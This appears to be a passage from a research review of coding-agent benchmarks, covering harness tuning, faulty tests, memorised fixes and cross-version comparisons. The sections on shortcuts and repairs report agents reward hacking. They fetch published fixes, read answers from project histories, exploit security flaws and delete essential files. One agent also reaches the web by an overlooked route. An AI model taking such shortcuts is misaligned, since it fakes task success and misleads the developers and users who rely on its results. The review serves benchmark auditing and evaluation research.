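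Lee and colleagues tuned and scored their harness on the same 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, without holding any out. They argued that this is standard practice on a public leaderboard and that a split would leave too few tasks to guide the search. They also checked the harness's code for task names and other strings that would reveal a memorised solution. Such checks are easier for a harness than for a trained model because a harness's code is readable. But they can't detect a harmless-looking change that was kept because it raised the score on those 89 tasks by chance.

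In the search log, the starting harness, a hand-tuned one called Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4%, and the first two revisions scored 5.6 and 6.7 points lower. Both contained a new instruction to clean up before finishing. The coding agent concluded that this instruction made the model delete files it still needed, and a version without it scored only 1.1 points below the start. The reasoning is sensible, but at a 13% flip rate, a difference between single runs on 89 tasks has to exceed about 7.5 points to stand out from noise, and all three drops are smaller than that. The next three revisions also scored below the start, which could mean the starting score was lucky.

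The final harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Random variation between reruns could account for a gap of up to 3.3 points, even with five attempts per task, so the 1.7-point gain with Opus is unproven even on the tasks used for tuning.

The Mendel Gödel Machine offers better evidence of transfer within a benchmark. Liu and colleagues tuned a harness for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 60 Polyglot tasks, raising its score on them from 50.8% to 93.2%. After tuning, they ran it on all 225 tasks, and it solved 210. That implies a pass rate of 93 or 94% on the 165 tasks not used for tuning. The gain therefore extended beyond the tuning tasks, unless the original harness was already far better on the other 165 than on those 60.

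### Other benchmarks

Transfer to a different benchmark is harder. Liu and colleagues also ran their Polyglot harness on 60 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. They moved a second harness, tuned on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, to two DeepSeek models. The table gives pass rates in per cent for the original harness and for the harnesses that the Huxley and Mendel systems produced from it.

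| Tuned on | Tested on | Model | Original | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | The development tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | The development tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | The development tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
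| SWE-bench Verified | The development tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

The Mendel harness gained 42 points on Polyglot and an average of 12 on the two new benchmarks. The 12-point gain equals 14 more tasks solved out of 120, which is more than rerun noise would normally produce. The Huxley harness gained 27 points on Polyglot but had no average gain elsewhere. A large gain on the development benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how much will transfer.

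It is less certain that the Mendel method itself caused the better transfer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent searches they ran. Repeating the searches might have produced a Huxley harness that transfers or a Mendel harness that doesn't.

Arbor's gains on web research also shrink on other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tuned a search harness on 50 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. Accuracy rose by 20.0 points on those questions and by 22.3 on 300 others, although results on the 300 again influenced which changes were kept. The finished harness gained 6.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 8.0 on DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark. The DeepSearchQA gain is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of more than 6 points.

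Manual tuning can transfer too, though perhaps not to terminal work. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in a harness built around Codex. Instead of continuing until the task was complete, the model was to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. No one reads the report, and a script reminds the model of its goal and tells it to continue.

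Rodionov developed the change on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. He then ran the same harness on AGI Maze, which consists of labyrinths, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the difference in score, in percentage points. The game scores reward both finishing and using few moves.

| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3 (development) | AGI Maze, single labyrinths | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
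|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | +7.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | +1.9 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | +6.5 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | +1.4 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The average gain falls from 4.3 points on ARC-AGI-3 to 2.4 on the labyrinths and 0.7 on Terminal-Bench. This experiment was repeated more than the others, with three full runs of nearly every configuration. Rodionov dropped one run from a few configurations because the model had tried to search the web through a route he had overlooked. At a 13% flip rate, the Terminal-Bench average has a margin of error of a little over 2 points. The instruction may therefore have no effect there, and a benefit of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

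The new instruction also made the model do more work, which raised costs by 2 to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 7 to 40% on the labyrinths. Rodionov doesn't claim that the new harness would perform better at equal cost.

### Other models

Harness changes seem to work fairly well with models other than the one used to tune them. In the table of Mendel results, the harness tuned with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised scores by 10 points with that model and by 17 and 30 points with the two DeepSeek models. These tests reuse the 60 development tasks, so they show that the changes don't depend on Qwen, but not that the changes work on new tasks.

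The DeepSeek gains may also be large because Liu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models with written reasoning switched off, while Qwen had it on. The tuned harness makes the model trace the fault before editing and revise its work afterwards, which may replace some of the missing reasoning. With reasoning on, the DeepSeek models would probably have scored higher with the original harness, and the gain might have been smaller.

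Hand-made changes can also carry over. In the leaderboard scores that Lee and colleagues list, Terminus-KIRA beats Terminus 2 by 11.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 5.4 points with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Again, these are tasks that its developers could study.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test in mathematics, changing both the problems and the model. They used 250 olympiad problems and the small model GPT-OSS-20B to tune a harness that looks up solved examples. On 200 new problems, with three attempts each, the harness improved accuracy by 3.0 points for that model and by 1.6 to 8.7 points for four others. The average gain was 4.7 points over no examples but only 1.3 over an ordinary keyword search for similar problems, so most of the benefit came from a standard technique that was available before the tuning began.

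### General and benchmark-specific changes

The code of the tuned harnesses helps explain these results. Some changes would be useful almost anywhere, others exploit features of one benchmark, and most do some of both. The best change in the Terminal-Bench search by Lee and colleagues was to list the container's installed languages, package managers, free memory and the contents of `/app` before the model's first turn. Any terminal agent could use such a list, which saves the model two to four exploratory steps, but the choice of `/app` fits the layout of the benchmark's containers.

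Checking work before submitting is the standard example of a general improvement, but it can also waste steps. Terminus-KIRA makes the model go through a checklist before it finishes. In some trajectories, each check reset the harness's record that the model had asked to finish, so the checklist appeared again. On a web server setup task, the model spent 30 to 60 steps verifying its work after it had essentially solved the problem.

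The Mendel harness for Polyglot has three main additions:

- The model reads the existing code and tests before it writes anything. The instruction includes a reminder that tasks may be in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python or Rust, which are exactly Polyglot's six languages.
- It writes down every required function name and the exact wording of error messages, then checks its solution against the list.
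- It runs the tests and repairs its code, up to five times.

Reading before writing is good practice on any project. Copying error messages word for word matters most where tests check the exact wording. Running the tests is also good practice, but its value depends on which tests the agent can see. Liu and colleagues say that agents had no access to private tests. If the visible Polyglot tests nevertheless overlap with the scoring tests, the agent can use them to check its answers before they are scored. On SWE-bench the agent never sees the scoring tests, which may be one reason the gain there was so much smaller.

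Their harness for SWE-bench Verified has a similar mixture. It traces a failing test to the code responsible and removes edits that seem unrelated to the problem or to the files the model has opened. It also includes a tool for faults in automatically generated documentation, which Sphinx, one of the benchmark's 12 projects, produces.

Rodionov tested a general change and a specific one on ARC-AGI-3. After adding the stop-and-report instruction, he had a script restart each game when the player lost, instead of leaving the restart to the model. The script raised the score by another 7.4 points on average, compared with 4.3 for the instruction, even though the model already knew the rule. Judged only by ARC-AGI-3 scores, the script was the better change, but it would be useless on Terminal-Bench, which has no lost games to restart.

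## Audits of the benchmarks: leaked solutions, faulty tests and shortcuts

Every experiment described so far relied on a verifier to decide which attempts succeeded. Some verifiers reject working code, some accept broken code, and most will accept a correct solution that the agent copied. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, so these errors can affect the agent itself as well as its results.

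To find faulty tasks, auditors read each task's description, tests, reference solution and some failed attempts, and judge whether a competent engineer could do what the description asks and still fail the tests. They can also check for contamination by asking a model about a task without showing it the project. If the model reproduces the maintainers' fix, the fix was probably in its training data.

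### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently check each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and used their judgements to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that many faults survived this review. The company audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

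| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of the code that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to include type hints, which are labels showing what kind of data a function expects. The maintainers' fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the task description doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

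One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, is based on a single change in which the maintainers fixed three faults in one function. The tests cover all three faults, but the task describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests can cause such trouble. If the same share of the whole benchmark were faulty, 297 tasks would be nearly impossible, yet the best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks solved. The audit supports a minimum of 82 faulty tasks out of 500, or 16.4%. The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests that reject good solutions, because o3 solved them consistently. They may still contain tests that are too lenient, which are hard to find by auditing frequently failed tasks.

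### Memorised fixes

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the claim that this parameter was added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing a benchmark task. The text-matching filters that Pi, Ivison and their colleagues used on their training data would remove such notes only if they repeated a task's wording. Any benchmark built from the history of popular projects has this problem, because later versions of those projects contain the answers.

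To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and its solution, and allowed it 15 turns to try different ways of getting the other model to reveal what it had memorised. A judge model rated each answer from no contamination to strong contamination. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

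All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a Django task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another task's description and produced the exact condition the maintainers had added, including a check on the password that the fragment didn't mention.

The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy word for word, but the maintainers' fix deleted those lines, and GPT-5's question had already described the behaviour that the fix removed. The model had clearly memorised Astropy's old code, which is less damaging than memorising the solution.

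OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite. It also didn't test whether the models could recite similar fixes from the same projects that are not in the benchmark, which would have helped to separate exposure to the benchmark from general familiarity with the projects. A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use that fix when working on the task. OpenAI reports evidence that exposure makes success more likely, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

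In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure how much memorised solutions affect scores. A Claude model estimated the probability that each submitted solution came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If a solution from any of the compared models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8 to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

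The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points (93.9% compared with 80.8%), so most of it remained. This is reasonable evidence that memorised text doesn't explain the difference between these two models. It is weaker evidence about either score alone, and the check would probably miss a model that had memorised only a parameter name, such as `edit_only`, and wrote the rest of the solution itself.

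### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete Pro fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit had found that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

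This audit began with an automatic filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, Codex-based agents ran the tests and explored each project, partly to see whether nearby code would settle an ambiguity in the description, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

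The two reviews broadly agree, but neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, and any broken tasks among those would raise the total. The reviewers also knew that every task they saw had been flagged, which may have made them harsher. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the reviews would have measured both effects.

The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, made with Claude's help the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, also found that tests that check too little were a very common fault. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so they never check the new behaviour.

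The same auditor found a task from the project Flipt whose tests require a wrong answer. The maintainers had implemented the operator "is not one of" so that it behaved exactly like "is one of", and wrote tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the original tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often such faults lead to a wrong verdict. It ran ten agent configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had a language model judge every solution. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged incorrect. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve has an interest in the result, 30 tasks is a small sample, and a language model can misjudge solutions. But OpenAI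 also found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject many correct solutions.

### What faulty tests do to a score

If Datacurve's error rates held for every task and every agent, an agent that truly solves a share *p* of the tasks would score

*s* = 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*) = 0.085 + 0.675*p*.

A perfect agent would score 76%, and one that solved nothing would score 8.5%, so a true improvement of 10 points would raise the score by only 6.75 points. The best score in OpenAI's account is 80.3%, which is above the 76% maximum. Either the error rates are overestimated, or the leading agents had become better than others at passing the faulty tests.

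An agent can become better at that by remembering solutions. For example, three imaginary agents might attempt the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A and B are equally good programmers, but B remembers details from many of the maintainers' fixes. C is a better programmer than either but remembers none of the fixes.

| Agent | 418 other tasks | 82 faulty tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 solved (90%) | 8 passed (10%) | 76.8% |
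| B | 376 solved (90%) | 49 passed (60%) | 85.0% |
| C | 397 solved (95%) | 8 passed (10%) | 81.0% |

B leads A by 8.2 points although it is no more skilled, and it also beats C. Even if C solved all 418 of the other tasks, it would score only 85.2%. These 82 tasks can decide the ranking when agents score near the top of the range, but they matter little when most agents score around 40%, because better agents can still score higher on the many other tasks.

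Current scores are well above that limit. In Liu and Han's runs without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 422 of the 447 easier tasks and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, for a total of at least 458 out of 492, or 93%. Liu and Han had left out eight tasks, so their set included at least 74 of the 82 faulty ones. Even if all of the model's failures, at most 34, were on faulty tasks, it passed at least 40 of them.

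A model that passes a faulty task may have remembered what the tests require, but it may also have solved the task without remembering them. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might solve some of them. A project's existing code often suggests what a new function should be called, and a model that has read a lot of Python may choose the same name as the maintainers. In *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, the contributor who discussed Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had not been sure that such a result was possible.

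Nobody can therefore calculate how much of a given model's score is undeserved, because that would require a version of the same model that had not seen the fixes, and no such version exists. For GPT-5.2, the 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, but some of those passes may be legitimate, and memory may also have helped on tasks with sound tests. Some errors also lower the model's score, since narrow tests reject correct work.

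An easier step would be to report a second score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that outsiders can't do this from OpenAI's audits, because the company published its findings without labelling each task. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with an audit trail covering what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the testers did about leaks, and the score on any cleaner subset. Companies currently disclose much less. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 has an asterisked note on the SWE-Bench Pro score about "evidence of memorization", and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote, but the original scores are still the ones featured.

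### Shortcuts in testing and training

An agent that hasn't memorised a solution can still pass by looking up the published fix, finding an answer left in the container, or interfering with the tests. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking because it satisfies the verifier without doing the task the verifier was meant to check.

In Liu and Han's early runs, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the maintainers' fix in 71% of their attempts. They were seldom just browsing. In 152 of these 312 cases, the agent's request included the number of the issue or code change it was working on, and in 310 the agent went on to edit a file. If the attempts that fetched a fix would otherwise have passed as often as those that never used the network, the lookups raised the score by about 18 points (0.71 × 25). The estimate is rough because the agents may have searched more on some kinds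 of task than on others.

The Claude models in those runs almost never fetched a fix, but VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve's audit caught Claude models reading the answer on SWE-Bench Pro, whose containers included the project's full history and therefore the fix. Differences between model versions, harnesses and instructions may explain the contrast. An agent might also treat searching the web for a solution differently from reading a file it already has. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

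Terminal benchmarks offer other ways to cheat, because the agent controls a whole machine. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) cites a study, with Bercovich as lead author, that found working shortcuts in over 15% of the tasks in five public terminal benchmarks. Agents in such a study are trying to cheat, so the figure measures the share of tasks that can be cheated and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent cheats. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, thinks this shouldn't reassure benchmark makers, because a test that is open to cheating loses its credibility even if today's models don't cheat.

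It is harder to measure how often agents cheat unprompted, because researchers can easily miss a shortcut they did not anticipate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known shortcuts, either a hidden solution or readable tests, in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that researchers can reliably tell when an agent has used one. It also varies what the agent knows about the weakness and whether the instructions forbid exploiting it. The method gives comparable rates for different agents, but only for these two kinds of shortcut.

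Shortcuts do more harm in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that passes the tests by a shortcut gets the same reward as one that solves the task. Because GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, it reinforces a shortcut most strongly on hard tasks, where every attempt without it may fail. The model may then use the shortcut on other tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently attempted reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently published security flaws or obtained answers from supporting services, and others broke the machine by deleting essential files. DeepSeek responded by tightening restrictions on files and network traffic and counting any crash the agent caused as a failed attempt. For its benchmark runs, it also cut internet access and removed project histories and leftover build files. DeepSeek still saw agents looking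 for exploits during testing but doesn't report how often they succeeded, so the effect on its published scores is unknown.

### Repairs and their costs

Cutting off internet access is the most direct fix. Liu and Han first relied on an instruction in the prompt, then blocked the connection. They had to drop eight tasks whose tests depend on a public web service, and OpenCode's search tools stopped working until they installed a program that OpenCode normally downloads at first use. Working offline is also unlike most programming, in which people look things up all the time.

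Terminal-Bench's makers kept internet access open from version 3.0 for that reason. They describe their instruction not to look for solutions as "surprisingly effective", though they give no figures. It may work better there than it did for Liu and Han because the models differ, or because most solutions to new Terminal-Bench tasks are not yet online. Relying on an instruction also makes scores depend on how well each model follows it, which the benchmark is not supposed to measure.

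Removing project history also takes away information that programmers use to find out when and why code changed. Epoch AI deletes only the history after the date of the issue, so the legitimate part remains. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, went further in its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS reduces the history to a single entry while the agent works and restores the original only for grading. CAIS also blocked access to GitHub. It warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures and that the standard copy of the benchmark in Harbor may still lack them. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore come from containers with very different protection.

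Terminal-Bench's separate container for grading makes tasks harder to write, because task writers must decide in advance which files to save for it, such as a database snapshot or a whole virtual machine image. The separate container also doesn't help if the agent copied its answer, because a copied file looks the same as one the agent produced by solving the task.

Bercovich recommends looking for weaknesses before release by telling an agent to cheat and reading what it does. He automated this for all proposed Terminal-Bench tasks. This check can only find shortcuts that the agent is able to discover, so a task that passes may fail a year later. In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), he adds that a fix can make a task impossible, so maintainers should rerun the normal solution after each one.

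Repairing an unfair verifier takes more judgement. As one check, Bercovich suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction, even naming the method to use. If an agent still fails with this guidance, the verifier probably accepts only the task author's own answer. Language models help with reviewing but sometimes flag odd problems, as when one marked an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Some tasks have taken months and well over 40 hours of work by an author and a reviewer. At that rate, a benchmark of 66 tasks would take more than 2,600 hours.

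Benchmark makers can also keep tasks secret. Scale Labs, which created SWE-Bench Pro, holds back 858 tasks and does not publish results on them. These tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the fixes, although it can't have practised on the tasks themselves. A separate set uses private code, which gives better protection. But outsiders can't audit secret tasks, and the benchmark's public set shows how much an audit can find. Ganhotra makes the same objection to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the tasks are or how they were checked.

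A benchmark can need many repairs even after careful review before release. Each task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 was checked with expert reviewers, a reference solution, and runs by ordinary and cheating agents. Within about a month, version 4.0 removed 8 of the 74 tasks and fixed 19 others, so more than a third of the set changed. Of the 8 removed tasks, four were too easy or had public solutions, two were tasks that models refused to do, and two had unresolved problems of quality or compatibility. The 19 fixes corrected instructions, containers and verifiers. The maintainers set the uniform eight-hour limit in response to the infrastructure noise that Anthropic had measured.

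Terminal-Bench's version numbers show whether a release requires rerunning agents, regrading their output or neither, which helps to limit the work such repairs create. Every agent has to run again when a release clarifies an instruction, but closing a shortcut in the tests requires only regrading the files each agent produced, which Harbor keeps.

Regrading takes little compute, but it isn't always equivalent to a new run. If an agent passed by a shortcut that no longer works, its stored attempt now fails, although the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed from the start. A full rerun avoids this problem but can take billions of tokens. One leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5.

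## Comparisons of the same models on older and newer benchmarks

Outsiders can't compare most commercial models with their base models, but they can test the finished models on an older and a newer benchmark. If two models tie on the older benchmark, but one scored well partly because it was tuned for that benchmark, the tuned model should score lower than the other on tasks that did not exist when its developers trained it.

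If one model's score drops more than another's between an older benchmark and a harder, newer one, the first model may have been tuned to the older benchmark. A drop alone isn't evidence of tuning, because every model scores lower on a harder benchmark. A larger drop can also have other causes. For example, the new tasks may require knowledge that the model lacks or more time than it is allowed.

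### Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0

In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reported scores for seven models on three versions of Terminal-Bench. Models marked "open" are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

| Model | Weights | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
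| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 82.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 1.2 percentage points apart on version 2.1 and 31.5 points apart on version 3.0. Scores near 90% have little room to differ in percentage points, so log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a pass rate *p*, are a better measure of the gap. In log-odds, the gap grows from 0.12 to 1.74. If version 3.0 were harder by the same amount for every model, each model's log-odds would fall equally, the gap would stay the same, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored about 40% on version 3.0.

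Terminal-Bench's own team compared six closed models on the same two versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 |

The gaps also widen here, but by less. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 doubles from 0.32 to 0.65, even though both models are from Anthropic and presumably had similar access to training tasks.

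### Saturation, new kinds of work and time limits

Saturation could hide a real difference between models on version 2.1. If some of its tasks are impossible, for example because of faulty tests, good models will score close together just below the highest attainable score, *c*. The log-odds corrected for this ceiling are ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 90.6%, so the ceiling can't be lower than that. With *c* at 90.6%, the corrected gap between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 0.60. A shared ceiling can therefore explain only part of the widening.

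The tasks also changed. Agents in version 3.0 may have to produce a formal proof, a chip design, a CAD file or a musical score, and some tasks involve several connected containers or a GPU. DeepSeek says its model trails on version 4.0 because of science tasks that need expert knowledge. Other results in DeepSeek's table support the idea that the size of the gap depends on the kind of work, since Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.53 in log-odds on DeepSWE and by 1.16 on ProgramBench.

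Time limits are a less likely cause of the low scores on version 3.0. Under the eight-hour limit of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 gained 8 to 10 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 0.6 and Kimi K3 lost 5. The new version also repaired or removed some tasks, so these changes may not be due to the time limit alone. Still, if slowness had been the main problem for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its score would probably have risen more.

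The method also requires the newer tasks to be new to the model, and they may not have been. Contributors develop Terminal-Bench tasks in public, and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two months after Terminal-Bench 3.0 appeared. DeepSeek's developers could have seen those tasks, although there is no evidence that they trained the model on them.

### Why stable rankings fit both explanations

The order of the models largely survives the move to version 3.0. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If *d* is the change in a model's rank and *n* the number of models, it is

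*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared changes in rank add up to 8 in both tables, which gives a rank correlation of 0.86 for DeepSeek's seven models and 0.77 for the Terminal-Bench team's six. With six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.77 about one time in ten.

Both saturation and over-tuning can leave models in the same order on older and newer benchmarks, so a stable ranking does not rule out over-tuning. Suppose model A solves 89% of the old tasks and model B solves 88%. If the old tasks are saturated, A is much the better model, but the tasks are too easy to show it. If B is over-tuned, it would have solved only 60% of them without practising on similar tasks. In either case, A does much better than B on new tasks, and the ranking stays the same. Over-tuning changes the ranking only when it has lifted a weaker model above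 a stronger one on the old tasks.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from first place on version 2.1 to third, and Grok 4.5 from second to fourth, but these changes mean little because the order on version 2.1 was close to arbitrary. The top six models in DeepSeek's table are within 2.7 points of one another on that version. With three attempts per task and a 13% flip rate, six equally good models would differ by about 3.9 points by chance alone.

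### The old benchmark under a single tester

A larger problem is that DeepSeek's table seems to combine results from several testers. Kimi K3's 88.3% also appears on the model's Hugging Face download page, *Kimi K3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.4% on version 3.0 matches the Terminal-Bench team's result in Codex. A model's scores on the two versions may therefore come from different harnesses and settings as well as different tasks.

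Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ran almost every model on version 2.1 in Terminus 2. The near-tie disappears in these runs, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 84.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 54.7%. The table shows how far each model is behind Claude Opus 5 in log-odds, with negative numbers for models that are ahead.

| Model | Version 2.1, DeepSeek's table | Version 2.1, Vals AI | Version 3.0 |
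|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.16 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2.23 |

In Vals AI's measurements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro already had most of its deficit on the old tasks, and the deficits of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash don't grow on the new version. Only Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fall much further behind on it.

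Vals AI's scores may understate some models' abilities because it enforced time limits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tables may also use different releases of the DeepSeek models. Settings can also change scores substantially. Vals AI measured 57.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, while Terminal-Bench's team measured 83.4% for the same pairing. The tie in DeepSeek's table is therefore an unreliable starting point for estimating over-tuning.

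Another pair of models gives better evidence that scores can diverge on new tasks. Vals AI measured the same score, 67.8%, for the open model GLM-5.2 and the closed model Grok 4.5. On version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team measured 5.1% for GLM-5.2 and 17.8% for Grok 4.5. This difference is much larger than the variation between reruns, but part of it may come from the harness, because GLM-5.2 ran in Claude Code and Grok 4.5 ran in Cursor's harness.

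### New issues from public projects

SWE-rebench has the same type of task as SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks are newer. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes how a team at Nebius keeps collecting GitHub issues and their fixes from after the models' training cutoffs. By June 2026 the benchmark had 860 Python tasks in monthly sets. A model can't have memorised fixes that didn't exist when it was trained, but it keeps any advantage it gained from training on issue repair. If a model scores lower on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified, leaked solutions may have raised its Verified score, though the newer issues may also be harder.

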